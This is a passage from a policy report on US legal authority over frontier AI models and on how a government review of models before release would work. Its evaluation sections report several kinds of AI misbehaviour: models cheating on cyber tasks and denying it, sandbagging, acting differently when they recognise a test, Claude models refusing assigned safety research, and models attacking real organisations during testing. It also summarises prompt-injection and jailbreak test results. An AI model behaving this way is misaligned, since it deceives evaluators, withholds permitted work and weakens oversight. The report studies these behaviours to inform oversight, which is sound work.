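The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers are themselves "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein notes that these items include equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, so an answer containing a working attack might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. Loveless makes the broader point in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software.

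This argument supports a narrower order than the one Anthropic received. The letter restricted the models themselves rather than just their dangerous answers, and most of what Fable 5 writes for a programmer has nothing to do with weapons. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Anthropic's reading of the text seems better, but the government has the practical advantage because its letter takes effect immediately and any challenge comes later.

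Export law is weakest for open-weight models, whose release is hardest to undo, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly claim this exemption too, though it fits open-weight models better. The Commerce Department could try to stop a developer before it publishes the weights, but that would raise the free-speech problems discussed below.

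### The Legion LegalTech suit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for litigators, brought the first legal challenge to the letter. It used Fable 5 to develop its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), its main claim was that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law discussed below.

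The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had then voluntarily dropped its claims. So no court decided whether a prompt is an export. Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer, and if it again withdrew the letter within three weeks, the courts might not have time to rule. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had sued partly because he feared the government would do the same to a company such as OpenAI.

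### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a very large customer, and it needs no special statute to stop buying a product. Standard federal contracts let an agency end a deal for its own convenience. In 2026 the Pentagon went further and tried to make its contractors drop Anthropic as well.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who decides how the military may use a model. In autumn 2025, while the two were discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing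 surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI makes possible. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either restriction.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

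The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, which is why two courts have reviewed it and reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
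| Lack of notice beforehand | Violated the Fifth Amendment | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The California judge found the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also retreated from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military had installed the model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that officials did not trust a company that criticised them, and the judge held that the First Amendment forbids punishing a company for such criticism.

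The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference, asking only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolving ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused some researchers' requests at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would breach its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse during an operation, whether or not its maker meant harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

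The government's strongest argument is that an army must be able to rely on its equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as worrying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants". But this worry applies to every large language model, and the Pentagon could have dealt with it by choosing another supplier, as Anthropic had offered to help it do. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic's petition argues the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That seems a fair description of the consequences, since many suppliers limit how customers may use their products.

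Both rulings are in force for now, so the injunction blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under the second statute (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

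A supply-chain designation can't keep a model off the public market, but it can be very costly. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. The two disputes of 2026 also put conflicting pressures on developers. Commerce acted against Anthropic because someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards, while the Pentagon, and later the D.C. Circuit, counted Claude's refusals against the company.

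### Memorandum 11 and regulation by contract

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June to spread advanced AI among national security agencies. It also requires defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that this includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor.

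A presidential memorandum binds agencies, not companies, and this one does not expand the grounds on which an agency may lawfully end a contract. The government interprets it as simply coordinating federal spending. A developer can argue that "pattern of conduct" is vague enough to include public criticism, in which case the California ruling on retaliation would apply.

Tillipman thinks purchasing could also make the voluntary review of frontier models compulsory in practice. An agency could give bidders credit for taking part, and later make it a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, is a precedent. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and eventually entered statute. Contractors can also pass such conditions down to their suppliers. In 2026 the Energy Department required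 its contractors to do this with a clause on "unbiased" AI, so a model developer may have to meet federal terms without signing a federal contract.

Federal contract requirements only influence companies that want federal business, directly or through a customer. That currently includes the major American developers, but not a Chinese laboratory or a small company that releases its model weights for free. A bidder can challenge the published terms of a contract, but would struggle to challenge a classified threshold on which those terms are based.

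### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about an industry and require companies to put defence orders ahead of others. Biden used the power to collect information when he imposed a reporting duty on AI developers in 2023, but Trump revoked the duty before any court had tested it.

Hegseth's threat of 24 February involved the government's power to compel supply. The government would argue that the act covers services as well as goods, that Claude was already on sale to the Pentagon, and that removing two contractual limits wouldn't require Anthropic to build anything new. Anthropic could answer that the act lets the government put its order ahead of others but not change the product. The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't offer, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale.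 It is unclear whether a limit on use counts as such a term. Anthropic's case would be stronger if Claude itself had to stop refusing certain tasks, because Anthropic would then have to retrain it.

Hegseth did not carry out the threat. The California judge treated it as evidence against him because it implied that the company was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with the claim, made the same week, that the company was a danger to it.

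The Defense Production Act is of little help to a government that wants to delay a model's release, because it is designed to obtain products rather than suppress them. The president may control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only if it is scarce and essential to defence, and it is hard to argue that a file anyone can copy is scarce. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

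### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Officials have used the act to impose sanctions, and the sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. The government could therefore use the act to restrict access to AI models without first settling whether access is an export.

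The government would have its strongest case if it named Chinese laboratories that distil American models, declared their conduct a threat and forbade US companies to serve them. A 2019 order on information technology already declares an emergency over foreign adversaries, but according to the Harvard Law Review it is a poor fit because it was aimed at imports.

A ban on all foreign users would be harder to defend. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protected Fable. That argument is helped by the fact that a model's answers are mostly text, though a court might treat an attack program written at a user's request differently from a book. IEEPA also does not cover an American developer's sales to American customers.

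In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, even though it allows the president to "regulate" imports. Courts would probably also reject an attempt to base a licensing system for AI on equally general wording.

### Is a model speech?

Even a clear statute has to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

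The closest precedents come from encryption, whose export the government also used to control. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held 2–1 that source code is a form of expression. It struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to prompt judicial review.

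Developers can't rely on *Bernstein* as binding law. The full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the courts never settled the main question. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

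A developer's best claim is that publishing weights communicates research, and that scientists study them much as cryptographers studied Bernstein's program. The government would reply that weights are more like a machine than an essay, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn how a model works, the way people read source code. The government's position is stronger still when it restricts a commercial service, although the text a model produces for its users may have some protection of its own, and no court has settled how much.

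### Could the danger justify a prior restraint?

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the government's best precedent for blocking a publication because it is dangerous. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though its author had relied on unclassified sources. The judge reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government would argue that the same reasoning applies to a model able to attack power grids or help make a pathogen.

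But in that case the Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government ask for an injunction, and no comparable statute exists for AI. The danger was also graver than any that tests of AI models have yet shown. The injunction failed because others published similar information and the government dropped the case. An order against an open-weight model could fail the same way if a foreign rival released an equivalent a few months later.

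A licensing law could include safeguards that reduce this risk. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. The letter to Anthropic included none of these safeguards.

### Has Congress been clear enough?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal.

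If Commerce used the deemed-export rule to decide which frontier models Americans could use, a developer would invoke the major questions doctrine and argue that Congress cannot have granted such a power through a definition of "export". The industry is huge, and Congress has debated AI licensing without enacting it. The government would answer that it is acting on national security, where courts usually interpret its statutory powers broadly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine does not ordinarily apply in that field, and only three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on it. A letter about one dangerous model would therefore be much easier to defend than a standing system for all frontier models.

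### What needs a new law

| What the executive may want to do | Can it do so now? |
|---|---|
| Stop a developer from sending closed weights abroad or giving them to foreign staff | Yes, by letter |
| Exclude a model from defence contracts | Yes, unless the full D.C. Circuit disagrees |
| Cut off foreign users of a hosted model | It did so in June, but the legality is unsettled |
| Forbid US companies to serve named foreign laboratories | Probably, after declaring an emergency |
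| Make a developer supply a model without its limits on use | Doubtful |
| Make every frontier developer submit its models for review | No |
| Keep a model from American users | Not directly |
| Stop an American developer from publishing weights | Very doubtful |

The executive can act quickly against foreign access and against companies that want its business, but it has little direct authority over a release to Americans. In June it avoided this limit only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the same letter may not work on a developer that can sort them.

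Rozenshtein concludes that Congress will have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI. A new law could let officials suspend a model for both Americans and foreigners. It could also require them to give reasons and go before a judge soon afterwards, which export law does not require. The law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, especially if it applied to open weights.

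## How would a government test a model and decide on its release?

If Congress passed a law giving an agency the power to review frontier models, a review would begin when a developer told the agency that it had a model the law covered. The developer would give examiners documents and access to the model. The examiners would run tests for several weeks, then report their findings and how confident they were in them. An official would then decide what the developer could do with the model. Checks would continue after release because both the model and its uses change.

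### Which models the review covers

The law needs a trigger, a measurable property that brings a model or its developer under review. The usual choice is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10²⁶. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type and that developers can measure it fairly easily. The trigger also exempts small companies automatically, because the biggest training runs cost too much for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden is light, because only a few companies can train frontier models and they do so only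 once or twice a year. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, which gives the agency time to prepare.

But a compute trigger can miss dangerous models, because larger pre-training runs are no longer clearly the main source of new capabilities, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways a developer can stay below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an old one, or using much more compute when the model runs. It suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, in another that reasons for longer or tries many answers. Developers might also spread one large run over many small, unmonitored computing clusters, a possibility that *The Closing Window* (2026) examines.

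Developers could manipulate the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules let a developer leave out discarded experiments and repeated calculations, the total will omit much of its work.

A threshold based on training cost has the same accounting problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Training cost is a good guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but the same capability tends to get cheaper as methods improve, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts increasingly dangerous models.

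A revenue threshold selects companies rather than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers as a whole. This approach covers everything a company does, including work on models it never releases. But a revenue threshold could miss a start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money before it sells anything, or a developer that gives its model weights away and earns little.

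Measured capability comes closest to what worries governments, and Executive Order 14409 uses it. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test, and a developer that wants to avoid review could test its model half-heartedly and report a low score. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system that goes further, in which outside assessors estimate the risk itself and the law sets a maximum. It says this is probably the ideal system, but that it would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

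*The California Report* calls all thresholds imperfect proxies and advises lawmakers to choose one that fits the purpose of the rule. For a release review, that suggests using two triggers in sequence. The agency can use compute or company size to identify a model early, then use a capability test to decide how much scrutiny it gets. The EU already has a version of this, since the European Commission can designate a model based on its capability even if it falls below the compute threshold, as the think tank Third Way notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

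### What the examiners test

A thorough review covers the model's capabilities, safeguards and conduct, and the security of its weights. Examiners test capabilities with the safeguards switched off to find the worst the model could do, because a thief or a skilled attacker may get past them. UK AISI tested the Astra models this way on its hardest cyber range.

The examiners then switch the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. The security company Gray Swan (2026) publishes comparisons of this kind in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray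 Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The results therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting through.

The model's conduct is harder to test, because examiners want to know what it would do if it had a chance to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company. Each model got safety research tasks that it could quietly do badly, such as preparing data to make another model less likely to protect itself. A separate model simulated the users and the computer system. Software flagged possible sabotage, and people checked a sample of the flagged transcripts.

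Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models, although two Claude models often refused to do safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. The researchers call this initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it wouldn't get caught, and no simulation can easily rule that out.

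Examiners have to inspect the company to learn whether the model's weights are secure, because testing the model can't show this. They need to find out who can copy the weights, how the company would detect a dishonest employee, and whether its hardware protects the weights while the model runs. *The California Report* found it unclear whether leading developers had adopted several such practices. Even if a model's safeguards test well, someone who steals the weights can run it without the filters.

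### Who does the testing

Government staff could test the model themselves, or the government could rely on independent verification organisations or embedded evaluators. They have different strengths:

| | Access | Skill | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Classified information about threats; access to the model depends on the law or the developer's consent | Hard to recruit at government pay | Start largely afresh with each model | No commercial tie to the developer, but exposed to political pressure |
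| Independent verification organisations | Depends on the licence and the contract | Can pay more and specialise | Can expand as demand grows | At risk if the developer chooses and pays them |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, including unreleased models | Learn the company's systems over time | Can test during training | At risk if the company can remove them, or if they grow too close to its staff |

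Even government testers may not get all the access they need. Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. Most outside evaluators have less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most see only what an ordinary user sees, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

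Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. The government would set standards for competence and independence, accredit the auditors and punish negligence. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with the industry, and that this division also avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. (Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they might benefit from the additional demand.)

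Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about private auditors who depend on a few large customers. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Gray Swan faces a similar conflict of interest because it also does private evaluations for AI developers. It says it pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and follows a published policy on such conflicts. It developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model had the worst result on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have led to lenient treatment on that test.

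Embedded evaluators can solve the problem of access if they have enough support. A writer who helped assemble an earlier evaluation team concludes in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the team should have worked inside and alongside the developers, but that it lacked the money and access to do so. A law could stop companies from dismissing embedded evaluators and require the evaluators to rotate between companies so they don't become too loyal to one.

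A sensible division would have the government run the tests that depend on secrets, such as those for cyberattacks and weapons, and leave most checks of company procedures to licensed auditors. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal use. But no arrangement can yet remove the need to trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

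### Why a pass is weak evidence

Examiners may fail to draw out some of a model's abilities. They measure what it does with the prompts, tools and computing budget they give it, and a more patient criminal might get further. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes UK AISI's warning that its results for the Astra models were "a floor, not a ceiling". A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

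Cheating can distort the result in the other direction, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look better at hacking than it is. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that UK AISI gave five frontier models cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Examiners therefore have to check the record of what the model did as well as its final score, which takes much longer than checking the score alone.

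The model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from UK AISI, tested whether 12 models could tell if each of 746 records of earlier sessions came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. The study measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, so it doesn't show how often models think about this unprompted.

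Some models fairly often mention that they might be in a test. In the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues tried to make the tests realistic by copying the tools of a real programming assistant, and on ordinary tasks the models could barely tell the simulation from real use. They could still tell on the sabotage tasks, probably because the tasks themselves were suspicious. An examiner can't fully avoid this, since the most dangerous situations are often ones that the model has never met in real use.

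Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, described in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models in control of simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But the researchers saw no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes, and in one episode the model suspected a simulation and took the dangerous action anyway. The two groups of episodes may also have differed in other ways.

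A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a test. According to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026), one outside evaluator thought this problem so serious that it did not expect testing to reveal much about a Claude model's alignment.

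Finally, a correct result can go out of date. A user may give the model better tools, connect several copies of it, or let it run longer, and the developer may update it without telling the examiners. Brundage and colleagues describe most current assessments as one-off "snapshots" and warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when, for example, the developer changes the model.

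### A worked example with 200 models

In a hypothetical example, developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 8 of the dangerous models (80%) and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones (10%). The agency holds the 27 flagged models and passes the other 173, including 2 dangerous ones.

Only 8 of the 27 held models, or about 30%, are dangerous, even though the test catches 80% of dangerous models. Safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Passing the test lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2% (2 in 173), but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

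Whether to hold a model depends on what a mistake would cost. A hold is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm that the hold would avert, and *C* is the cost of the delay. That cost includes lost defensive use as well as lost sales, since hospitals and software companies can't use a model on hold to find their own weaknesses.

Suppose *H* is $10 billion and *C* is $1 billion. Holding a model is then worthwhile if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. The agency should hold the flagged models, which have a 30% chance of being dangerous, and release the others, which have a 1.2% chance. Releasing all 200 models without a test would cause $100 billion of harm, and holding all of them would cost $200 billion. Following the test would cost $27 billion in delays and $20 billion in harm from the two dangerous models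 it missed. The total is $47 billion, so an imperfect test can be well worth having.

The result depends on how good the test is and how common dangerous models are:

| Change to the example | Chance that a held model is dangerous | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1.2% |
| The test catches only 40% of dangerous models, because many recognise it | 17% | 3.4% |
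| The test wrongly flags only 2% of safe models | 68% | 1.1% |
| Only 2 of the 200 models are dangerous | 7% | 0.2% |
| 40 of the 200 models are dangerous | 67% | 5.3% |

If only 2 of the 200 models are dangerous, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls below the 10% needed to justify a hold. The agency should then run further tests before holding any release, or review only a smaller group of riskier models.

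The stakes matter just as much. If defenders urgently need a model and delay costs $3.5 billion, the agency should hold it only if the probability exceeds 35%, so it should release even flagged models. It should also release them if a foreign open-weight model is about to offer the same capability, because a hold might then avert only a quarter of the harm, or $2.5 billion, which raises the required probability to 40%. But if the possible harm is $100 billion and delay costs $1 billion, the required probability falls to 1%. Even a model that passed the test is then too risky to release, and the agency needs a better test.

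No real agency will know these figures precisely. The calculation is still useful because officials have to state how likely they think the harm is, how much of it a delay would prevent, and who would bear the losses. A developer could then dispute a particular assumption instead of just complaining about the decision.

### What the agency can decide

The agency doesn't have to choose between a full release and a ban. It can:

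- allow the release;
- stage it, so that a small group gets the model before everyone else;
- attach conditions, such as identity checks for risky uses or a new test after each major update;
- hold the model until the developer fixes a particular problem;
- recall a model that is already in use.

The right choice depends on which test the model failed. If it has dangerous capabilities but its safeguards withstand long attacks, releasing it with conditions may be enough. If the safeguards are weak, the agency can delay its release or limit it to trusted partners until the developer strengthens them. A model that behaves badly on its own might be acceptable as a chatbot but not as an agent with access to other computers. If the weights are poorly protected, limiting the number of customers helps little, because someone can steal the weights without being a customer.

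Staged release is often the best compromise because it reduces both the harm and the cost of delay. In the version of the example where a delay costs $3.5 billion, holding a flagged model isn't worthwhile. But suppose a staged release averts 80% of the harm and costs only $1 billion, because defenders get the model at once. Its expected benefit is 0.3 × $8 billion, or $2.4 billion, which is more than twice its cost.

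Each stage needs a purpose and criteria for ending it. Before a preview ends, for example, the partners might have to fix the most serious flaws the model finds, and the developer might have to go two weeks without discovering a major bypass. Without such criteria, a preview can turn into an indefinite hold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing capability thresholds specify what developers must do but provide little guidance on who may obtain a capability. It proposes assigning models to tiers that determine who gets access. A verified network defender could then get hacking tools that are unavailable to the public.

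However, a first stage without serious misuse is only weak evidence that a wider release would be safe. If one user in 10,000 would seriously misuse a model, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a person, and the chance is lower if the developer has vetted the users. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it reveals little about how criminals will behave.

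A recall works only if the developer still controls the model, and it hurts customers who rely on the model for their work. Rasser argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for problems found after release, so officials turn to overly broad measures. A review agency could instead order the developer to switch off one feature, tighten a filter or suspend a group of users. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still stage the release by first offering the model through its own servers.

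### What a review at release misses

A review at release comes too late to prevent break-outs like those of 2026, which happened during testing and training, or to stop a model from helping to build a more capable successor. If the developer never releases the model, no review takes place.

Reviewing training and internal use would close this gap, but it is more intrusive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators already want outside testing during training. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that developers using more than 10²⁶ operations report confidentially to the government on advances from automated research. If a serious threat remained, the government could ask a court to stop development, internal deployment or outside use.

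It is hard to decide when internal use should trigger a review, because programmers in an AI company use models all day and the agency can't examine every session. The AI Futures Project notes that auditors would have to determine which interactions help automate AI research. A practical rule might require a report when a developer first lets a new model work for long periods without supervision, or gives it access to the systems that train its successors. Embedded evaluators could check whether the developer had reported honestly.

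### Could the existing institutes do this?

CAISI, the obvious candidate for the job in the United States, is underfunded. Its budget has stayed at $10 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. A bill before the House would double CAISI's funding, but its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

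CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would cover few hard tests. The head of an evaluation company told Axios that a realistic hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, or a quarter to half of the budget. Such tests also soon become too easy. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it.

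Money also affects hiring, because the people who can do this work earn far more at the companies they would be testing. CAISSI has also had trouble keeping directors. The White House forced one out in April within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as SC Media reported in *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISSI's parent institute, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

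CAISSI has also largely stopped publishing its findings. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Internal testing continued. At least one assessment, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, has come out since, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

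The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could be true, and without published results, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had interfered.

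UK AISI is much better equipped. It has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the British government announced another £120 million for it in October without saying over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Even with this funding, testing has not been safe or easy. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests. An agency that reviewed every frontier model would need secure facilities and staff to watch the tests, as well as people who can design them.

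## What oversight laws have been enacted or proposed in the United States?

The United States has no federal law that requires a review of frontier models before release. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build them, mostly by making them publish safety plans and report accidents. Several bills in Congress would let federal officials stop a model. The bills differ on whether the developer must first show that a model is safe enough or the government must first show that it is too dangerous.

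### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest requirements for those that also earn more than $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover independent assessment, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

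New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Tam in *United States*, Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of developers' compliance starting in 2028, while Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk-reporting channels and whistleblower protection.

Two other California bills concern auditors. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify models and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits, while AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would limit their financial ties to the companies they audit.

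SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary framework binding, but the developer still writes the framework and can change it. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent this.

The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped 100 gangs steal $50 million each, the total loss would be $5 billion, but no single theft would qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the first draft of the main federal bill left out the words "single incident". The version introduced in July includes them.

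### How the FRONTIER Act would work

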